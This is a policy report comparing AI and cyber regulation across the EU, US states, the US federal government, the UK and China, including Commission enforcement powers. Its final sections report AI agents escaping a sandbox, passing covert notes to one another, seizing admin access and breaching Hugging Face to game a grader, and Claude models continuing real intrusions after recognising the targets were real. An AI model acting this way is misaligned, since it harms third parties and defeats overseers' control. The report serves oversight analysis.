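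Anthropic warned that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. Whether they do depends on the training, because a distilled model can learn refusals from the answers it imitates. But the company doing the copying may have little reason to keep those refusals, and can remove them.

In response, Anthropic built programs to detect coordinated requests, shared technical signs of the campaigns with other developers and cloud companies, and began work on making Claude's answers less useful for training. Limiting each account's use would not have been enough, because the sixteen million exchanges were spread over 24,000 accounts, an average of only about 700 each, which a busy programmer could reach.

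It is unclear whether Commitment 6 covers distillation. Using fraudulent accounts could count as "unauthorised access", but most of Appendix 4 deals with the weights, which never leave the provider's servers during distillation. The Commission should settle this in guidance, because a provider could otherwise meet every listed measure while a hostile state copied much of the model's dangerous capability.

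### States as lawful users

The Act leaves national security to the member states. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies regardless of who carries out the activity, so it can cover a private contractor as well as an army.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. The Act does not apply to a tool that a defence ministry builds on a commercial model to look for weaknesses in enemy networks. But if the ministry later lends the tool to the police to investigate fraud, the preamble indicates that the Act applies to that use, because ordinary law enforcement is not national security.

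The exclusion also refers to AI systems, while Article 55 concerns models. A provider that sells a general-purpose model to the public keeps its duties even if an army is among its customers. It is less clear whether those duties apply to a model that a company trains only for a defence ministry, though such a model might never reach the EU market in the ordinary sense.

Oversight is harder when a provider gives a government agency a version of its model with fewer refusals than the public one. The Code expects the provider to assess that version too, but the agency's use of it may fall outside the Act, and the agency's government may forbid the provider to discuss it. The AI Office could then be assessing a model without knowing about its most dangerous version.

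The exclusion takes the attacking agency's system outside the AI Act, but it does not make an attack on another country lawful. The victim has to rely on other law and on diplomacy.

### Sanctions, attribution and indictments

Since 2019, the EU has been able to freeze the assets of people and organisations responsible for serious cyberattacks and ban those people from entering its territory. The rules apply to attacks from outside the EU that threaten it or its member states, including some failed attempts. The EU can also respond to attacks on other countries, which could matter if someone steals a model from an American company. The rules apply whether or not the attackers used AI.

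All EU member states must agree to each sanctions listing. The first listings, in July 2020, named six people and three organisations linked to attacks including WannaCry and NotPetya, which had spread around the world in 2017. By January 2025 the list had grown to only 17 people and four organisations.

Formally blaming a state, known as attribution, is a political decision separate from a listing. Each member state makes that decision for itself, though the EU can issue a joint statement. In May 2022 the EU issued one blaming Russia for an attack on the KA-SAT satellite network that had cut internet connections across Europe as the invasion of Ukraine began.

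Governments often can't publicly prove what they know about who carried out an attack. Gekker and colleagues write that the United States generally succeeds in identifying who is behind a major attack but finds it harder to produce publicly credible evidence, and that without such evidence the accused state can deny involvement. A model provider's records could help, especially if they include the attacker's instructions to the model. The EU has not yet named anyone responsible for the October 2026 attack on the Commission, and it can't impose sanctions until it identifies a suspect.

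Prosecutors can charge individual officers, as the United States did in 2014 with five members of the Chinese military. None of the five has stood trial. An indictment can still make foreign travel risky for officers whose own country will never surrender them. In 2018, Belgium arrested Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to steal aviation secrets, and sent him to the United States, where a court sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

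In 2015, UN members endorsed voluntary norms against damaging critical infrastructure and against knowingly allowing attacks from their territory, but these norms do not ban espionage. The same year, the United States and China agreed not to steal trade secrets online to give their companies a commercial advantage. A government that stole model weights could claim that it did so for national security, a purpose the agreement did not cover.

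### Whether these measures deter

The 2015 agreement is some of the best evidence that pressure can work, but at most it seems to have reduced one kind of theft for a few years. The security firm FireEye reported in 2016 that it was seeing far fewer break-ins by China-based groups. But the decline had begun about a year before the agreement, and the groups may have become better at hiding. In 2018, American prosecutors accused hackers linked to China's security ministry of continuing to steal commercial secrets.

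The record of sanctions is less encouraging. In 2020 the EU listed two units of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. In 2025, Western agencies warned that one of them was still breaking into companies that delivered aid to Ukraine. Sanctions may have prevented other attacks, but they did not stop this unit. They have little effect on an officer who has no money in Europe and no plans to visit.

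Gekker and colleagues included a national deterrence strategy among their top ten priorities for AI security, based on the views of more than 20 experts and officials. They argue that foreign governments may see no clear consequences for stealing American AI, and that even partly changing those governments' calculations would help. This is expert judgement about what might work, not a measurement of past effects. They also warn that publicly declaring a model worth protecting could make it a more attractive target.

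Deterrence is weakest against the theft of model weights. A state that attacks power grids may face retaliation after each attack, but it needs to steal a model only once, and no sanction can make it give up every copy. Preventing the theft is therefore more valuable than punishing it. Attribution still helps, because other providers can learn from it which methods the thief used and which of their own systems to check.

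## Rules outside the European Union

Most leading model providers are American or Chinese, so the laws of those countries affect what attackers anywhere can do with a model. Three American states regulate the largest developers, and in 2026 the federal government intervened directly in the release of models with strong hacking capabilities. The United Kingdom tests models by agreement with their developers. China regulates AI services offered to its public and relies on its cybersecurity law to cover much of what those regulations do not.

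### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it applies to developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The example model, with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, exceeds the EU threshold but not California's. Its developer would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens to come under SB 53.

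California has no procedure for designating a smaller model that turns out to be good at hacking. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but can only recommend changes.

Most of SB 53's duties apply only to "large" developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and explain the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require it to use outside evaluators, run any particular test or show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

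The law is clearer than the AI Act about models that a company keeps in-house. The developer's framework must cover the risk from internal use, and the developer must send summaries of its assessments of that risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. These duties would have applied to the internal OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face break-in if that model was above the compute threshold.

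### Attacks that people direct

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
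- carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had committed them, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's condition about human oversight applies to cyberattacks as well as to extortion and the other crimes, because it modifies the word "conduct", which covers them all. A cyberattack that people direct is therefore not a catastrophic risk under the law, however much damage it does. But a model that gives a terrorist expert help with weapons does meet the definition.

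Suppose a gang uses a model to attack a payment company. The gang chooses the target, reviews what the model finds at each stage and tells it when to start moving money. The attack causes $1.2 billion in losses. Because people supervised the model throughout, SB 53 did not require the developer to plan for such an attack and does not require it to report this one.

Suppose a business leaves an agent running over a weekend to do routine maintenance, and the agent breaks into the same payment company without being told to, causing the same losses. Nobody was supervising the agent, so the definition covers this attack if the risk was foreseeable, and the developer must report the harm.

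In most of the recorded cases, including the 2025 espionage campaign, people made the main decisions, as in the gang's attack. The Hugging Face break-in was closer to the agent's attack, but there is no sign that it injured anyone or caused close to $1 billion in damage.

SB 53 does not define "meaningful", which leaves room for argument about attacks with very little supervision. For example, a criminal might tell an agent to extort money from hospitals and not check on it for a week. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates set general goals and left nearly all the work of one theft to Claude, but made the ransom demands themselves. The theft might count as lacking meaningful supervision, but the extortion would not. A developer could therefore have more responsibility when a criminal supervises the model less.

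A court would probably need clearer wording to include attacks that people direct, because the text refers to human oversight in general, which includes a hacker's. California's attorney general could argue for a broader reading, on the grounds that the legislature did not have a hacker's supervision in mind. Support for that reading comes from the law's opening findings, which mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the dangers of malicious use and malfunction, and from the law's requirement that courts interpret it liberally.

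The damage threshold would exclude most blackmail in any case. More than 2,000 victims would have to pay $500,000 each, the highest demand in the 2025 extortion case, for the loss to exceed $1 billion. The losses would also have to come from a single incident, so the harm caused by many separate blackmailers would not be counted together, although it can be under the EU rules.

A company can still bind itself to do more. SB 53 penalises a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, so a promise in the framework to guard against human attackers may be enforceable. But the company can omit the promise, or remove it later if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

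### Reports and penalties in California

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

California's definition of a reportable incident covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, which might come months later, when nobody could trace it to the theft. A foreign state could therefore copy a leading model's weights without the developer having to tell California, whereas the EU's Code requires a report within five days.

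The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. That is 0.01% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion a year. Smaller developers above the compute threshold must also report incidents, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that amendments aligned its compute and revenue thresholds with California's. The text published by the New York State Senate (2026) also adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the condition about human oversight. That definition would cover the agent's attack on the payment company but not the gang's. A broader reading is harder to support in New York than in California because the New York act's findings do not mention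 hacking.

New York is stricter about timing, requiring a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours after it determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme. Large developers must file a statement with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a covered model in New York, and must share the office's costs. The office can add reporting requirements that serve safety and transparency. It could perhaps use this power to ask how many accounts each company has banned for hacking, which would give the state some information about attacks outside the definition.

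Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, and most of it also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its definition of catastrophic risk as "virtually identical" to those of the other two states. The compute and revenue thresholds are also the same. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and the maximum penalties match New York's.

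From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York have no equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under the engrossed bill, the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

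The Illinois bill requires the auditor to examine the developer's compliance and internal controls, although Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes these as safety audits of models. The auditor does not have to test whether the model can break into computer systems, and a company whose framework ignored attacks directed by people could pass. An audit can still establish whether a company carries out the tests and applies the safeguards it describes, which outsiders otherwise have to take largely on trust.

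### The federal order of June 2026

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government systems, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

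A developer cannot look up a classified threshold, and outsiders cannot check whether the government applies it evenly.

The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government would help choose. This first limited release may come well before the public launch. The order does not require developers to add safeguards or report attacks.

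The order addresses attacks that people direct mainly in its part on prosecution. It tells the attorney general to prioritise cases under existing laws, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, against anyone who uses AI to break into computers. For defenders, it sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. It also tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

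The administration finalised the framework in August but has not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents under freedom-of-information law and reached an agreement with the government in September. The government then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The public therefore cannot see what developers have agreed to, or what happens if a model proves too dangerous.

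### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees in the United States, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (Associated Press, 2026) calls the licence requirement the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced models.

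The government cited national security but did not make the letter public at the time. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. He claimed the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only a few minor flaws. It said the government already knew of those flaws and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them.

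Rozenshtein considered the facts unclear. Testing Fable and GPT-5.5 on the same flaws could have settled much of the dispute, because a jailbreak adds little danger if attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

The letter relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

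Both grounds were new in this setting. Mayer Brown found no earlier case in which the department had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A customer who sends requests to Fable never receives its weights. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the department lacked this power.

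Rozenshtein nevertheless found the department's authority plausible. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items. These items can include equipment and software for cyberattacks, so some of a model's answers might be covered. That argument better supports controlling dangerous answers than banning all foreign use. The military-intelligence ground has a similar weakness because it concerns particular countries, while the letter covered foreign nationals from every country, including allies.

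On 26 June the department exempted Mythos 5 for certain trusted partners and for foreign staff at those partners and at Anthropic. According to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, it lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards. Access resumed on 1 July. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. By then, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers.

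### Whether the federal approach amounts to licensing

Critics from different political camps regard the federal system as licensing in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the political right, argues that the June order really created an involuntary approval regime and that events since then have proved it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the liberal Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

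Their best evidence is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, while Anthropic's public model was still offline, OpenAI confirmed that it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to partners vetted by the government. OpenAI described this as a "short-term step" at the government's request, but according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company had acted under pressure. OpenAI had just watched the government shut down a competitor's model, so it was not in a good position to refuse.

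The government says participation is voluntary. The executive order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. Sacks presented the export controls as a reluctant last resort. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

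The critics have the better argument about how the system works in practice. The order's disclaimer applies only to the order's section on frontier models and does not limit the Commerce Department's export powers. Anthropic was subject to a licence requirement from 12 to 30 June. The government has not required every developer to get approval, but it can intervene case by case and has published no standard for when it will do so.

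That power covers the misuse that the state laws leave out, since the government's concern was what people could do with Fable. It also works much faster than a duty to publish a framework. But a company cannot prepare for a standard it has not seen, and it may suspect political motives. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued earlier in June that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found too dangerous, with safeguards against favouritism. Congress would have to pass a law to create such a system.

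### The United Kingdom

The UK has no law aimed specifically at providers of the most capable models. It relies on the AI Security Institute, which tests leading models under voluntary agreements with their developers. The institute has no legal power to demand access, delay a release or fine a company that refuses. It can download and test an open-weight model without asking, but it cannot make the developer act on the results.

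The voluntary system has produced some of the best public evidence on models' hacking ability, including the Zero Energy results, partly because developers want expert testers. Its weakness would show if a company stopped cooperating or released a model against the institute's advice.

In July 2024 the UK's Labour government announced plans to legislate on the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill to do so by the end of 2025. In November 2025 it introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which concerns the organisations attackers target, such as data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT, and includes deadlines of 24 and 72 hours for reporting incidents. The bill does not require a model's provider to prevent misuse.

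The main UK law against the attackers themselves is the Computer Misuse Act 1990. A person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform "any function" in order to get access they know is unauthorised. This wording is broad enough to cover someone who tells an AI agent to break in. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for simple unauthorised access, ten years for impairing a computer, and life for the most serious attacks, such as those that endanger lives. Blackmail is a separate offence with a maximum sentence of 14 years.

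The Act also makes it a crime to supply a program or data "believing that it is likely to be used" for hacking. This is broader than the EU directive, which covers only tools designed or adapted primarily for crime. The British wording might cover a developer that publishes a model's weights knowing that some people will use them in attacks. However, a case against the maker of a general-purpose model is unlikely, because guidance tells prosecutors to consider whether a tool is widely used for legitimate purposes.

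### China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services have applied since August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. They have no compute threshold, so they cover a small company's chatbot as well as a leading model. They do not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public.

A provider that discovers a customer using its service for illegal activity must respond, for example by warning the customer, restricting functions or closing the account. It must also keep records and report the activity to the authorities. This duty covers hacking and extortion directed by people, even with only one victim. The Measures set no deadline for these reports.

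In China, testing before release focuses on dangers other than cyberattacks. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Technical requirements from February 2024 call for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and acceptable answers to at least 90% of those sampled. The 31 risks listed in the requirements mostly concern the content of answers, such as political material, discrimination and violations of other people's rights. The requirements mention malicious software as a longer-term concern but include no test of whether a model can break into a network.

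China's Cybersecurity Law bans supplying tools made specifically for hacking, and bans giving technical support to people known to be attacking networks. Amendments in force since January 2026 raised the maximum fine for some violations with especially serious consequences to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). Network operators must also report major incidents on their own systems. Since November 2025, the deadline has been one hour for critical infrastructure and four hours for most other companies. The theft of a model's weights from a Chinese provider could fall under this rule.

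Since 2021, China has also required makers of network products to report any flaw in them to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about it. This rule matters more as AI models get better at finding software flaws. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, requires a report only once attackers are exploiting a flaw. Critics outside China fear that the Chinese government passes unfixed flaws to its own hackers.

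The Interim Measures protect people outside China much less than people inside it. They do not cover someone in Europe who downloads a Chinese open-weight model and uses it in an attack. They also offer little reassurance about attacks by the Chinese state, because providers report to authorities that are part of the same government.

### How the rules compare

If the 2025 extortion of 17 organisations happened today, a provider that had signed the EU's Code would probably have to report it as a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. A provider in China whose customer did the same would have to act against the account and tell the authorities. The three American state laws would require no report, because a person directed the attack and the losses were far below $1 billion. British law would punish the extortionist but would not require the provider to report the attack.

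| Jurisdiction | Threshold | Cyber harm covered | Time to report | Testing | Maximum penalty for companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those people direct | 2 days for irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for other serious breaches (Code only) | Compulsory, including adversarial testing | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
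| California | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Attacks without meaningful human oversight that cause mass casualties or losses above $1 billion | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Developer follows its own framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York (from 2027) | Same as California | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 if lives are at risk | Developer follows its own framework | $1 million, then $3 million |
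| Illinois (from 2027) | Same as California | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 if lives are at risk | Own framework, with annual independent audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| US federal order | Classified test of hacking ability | Advanced cyber capabilities | None | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days | None under the order; export controls carry their own penalties |
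| UK | None | Any unauthorised access, under criminal law | None for model providers | Voluntary, by the AI Security Institute | None specific to model providers |
| China | Any generative AI service offered to the public | Any illegal use by a customer | No fixed time for misuse; 1 or 4 hours for major incidents on the provider's own network | Security assessment for some services, mainly of content | Suspension of the service; fines of up to 10 million yuan under the Cybersecurity Law |

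## The Commission's powers and their first use

The Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules on providers of general-purpose models, and its AI Office does the daily work. Its powers range from asking questions to taking a model off the market. In autumn 2026 it used the mildest of these powers, asking questions, on OpenAI and Anthropic after their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

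### Requests for information

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand the documents a provider must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information needed to check compliance. In a misuse case, that could include the results of hacking tests or the records of a banned account. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information sought, the deadline, and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. A provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for any errors.

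The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending a request. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can send a second request if a provider ignores the first, and the provider risks a fine if it ignores that one too. The Act does not require a second request before a fine.

### Access to a model

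The AI Office can also test a model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this if the provider's documents are not enough to establish whether it complies, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The second ground does not require suspicion that the provider has broken the rules, so a series of attacks using the same model could be enough.

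Article 92 mentions access through an API and to source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, also lets the Commission ask for the weights, the infrastructure that runs the model, and the means to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own staff have. The provider may not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation, which probably means that the AI Office could insist on a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests when it tests hacking ability.

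The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logs that would record the Commission's testing. Otherwise the provider could learn which attacks the testers had tried and train the model to refuse only those.

Independent experts can do the testing on the Commission's behalf. When it judges their independence, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with the provider over at least the previous 12 months. This could count against companies such as Irregular, which has tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic.

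### Mitigation, restriction and recall

The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds of measure that the Commission can request "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- mitigation of a systemic risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern";
- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

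Under the first item in Article 93(1) of the EU AI Act, the Commission can make providers comply with Articles 53 and 54. Article 54 requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative there. The item leaves out Article 55, which contains all the duties on systemic risk. The Commission therefore apparently has to evaluate a model before it can order better safeguards against hackers, even if the provider's own documents already show that the safeguards are weak.

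Read literally, the third item in Article 93 lets the Commission take a model off the market without an evaluation, though the Commission needs one before it can order a better filter. A court would probably expect the Commission to try the milder measure first, so in practice an evaluation is likely to come before either measure.

A provider can avoid an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue, such as checking the identity of customers who ask for exploits. The Commission can make the commitments binding and close the matter. It can reopen the case if the provider breaks them.

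The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, even before it opens proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach. But Articles 91 to 93 and 101 do not mention interim measures, so a provider could argue in court that the regulation went beyond the Act.

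### Fines

Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion:

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

The maximum is €600 million. For a company with a turnover of €200 million:

0.03 × €200 million = €6 million

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, 3% is €6 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 7.5% of turnover. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million, and below that the maximum is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. The Act's higher limit of 7% applies only to banned uses of AI.

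Under Article 101, the European Commission may fine only a provider that intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules, failed to answer a request properly, disobeyed a measure under Article 93 or refused access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is the same for each, so a provider can be fined as much for hiding a bad test result as for releasing a dangerous model.

When the Commission sets a fine, it considers how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. It also considers the provider's commitments under the Code, which gives companies another reason to sign.

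The Commission can impose a fine within five years of the conduct, or within five years of its end if the conduct continued. Each request for information restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years in most cases. This helps when an attack, such as the theft of model weights, is discovered late.

### Alerts from the Scientific Panel

A panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026, can prompt the AI Office to use these powers. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The second ground could apply to a small model that is unusually good at hacking.

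An alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons. At least a simple majority of members must vote for it, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). That means 31 votes if all 60 places are filled. The Commission does not have to act on an alert. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider for the panel's own work.

### The provider's rights

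Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The provider can then see the Commission's file, but normally only outside lawyers and experts it has named in advance may read the unredacted documents. This restriction matters in cyber cases because the file may describe unfixed flaws.

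Providers also have the rights in Article 18 of an older EU regulation on product safety checks, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* explains. These include a chance to respond before the Commission orders a measure, unless the matter is too urgent. Providers normally have at least ten working days to respond. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

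In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. The company had turned off the filters that block hacking requests from customers. It ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with access to an internal service for installing software packages.

Agents had been misusing that service for two months. In May, during training, they began leaving one another notes in it, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. OpenAI later published a technical report that lists several missed warnings. One OpenAI team saw the notes and the internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the agents' activity, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken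 administrator control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, repaired it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

The agents went looking for ExploitGym solutions and guessed that Hugging Face might host them. On 10 July, one agent found 14 access keys that Hugging Face users had left publicly visible, and shared them with the other agents. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained internal passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

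Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. The company also reported it to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network only on 19 July, the day agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. It connected this activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and made this public the next day.

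The agents gained nothing from the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of them already had the right answer to their task but wrongly believed that the grading program also checked how they had found it. In its reasoning, one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and weighed this against its goal of finding a solution.

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, pointed out that nearly all the public detail about the intrusion comes from OpenAI, the company responsible. The security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its findings, and Hugging Face had detected the intrusion independently. A regulator that can demand the original records does not have to rely on OpenAI's account.

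### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records, which showed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations in six runs. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with the company's testing partner, Irregular, which had left the connection open.

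In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7's fictional target had the same name as a real website. The model attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the system was real but continued the attack.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded the malicious package to PyPI. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans packages for malware. Mythos 5 stole that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

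An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic identified all three on 24 July, notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

Anthropic considers its cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its models used an open connection while OpenAI's escaped containment. This is a fair account of how Claude reached the internet, but it does not justify Opus 4.7's continued activity.

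### Why these cases test the same powers

Staff had asked the models to attack only simulated targets, so the breaches belong mainly under loss of control, not misuse.

The Commission has the same powers whether a person or the model itself chose the victim of a cyberattack. In either case it can request documents and test models, and any fine for poor risk management would rest on Article 55. How it handles the breaches in which the model chose the victim will therefore affect what providers expect when a customer is the attacker.

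### From notification to planned proceedings

OpenAI and Anthropic each told the Commission about their breaches before making them public on 21 and 30 July respectively. Commission officials confirmed this to reporters on 31 July, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission's power to fine began on 2 August.

The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Only some of the most advanced providers received them, because the Commission was already in close contact with others. Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give to external evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright.

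In September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report on the German wiki, but would not say when. He added that incident reports "are not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take, The Next Web reported.

Virkkunen discussed the August requests with the Scientific Panel on 9 October. One question in the requests was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the breaches. Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), says the AI Office sent formal requests after finding that the documents the companies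 had volunteered were insufficient.

In November the Commission pressed both companies for more detail about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, safety and security. The panel supplied some of the questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

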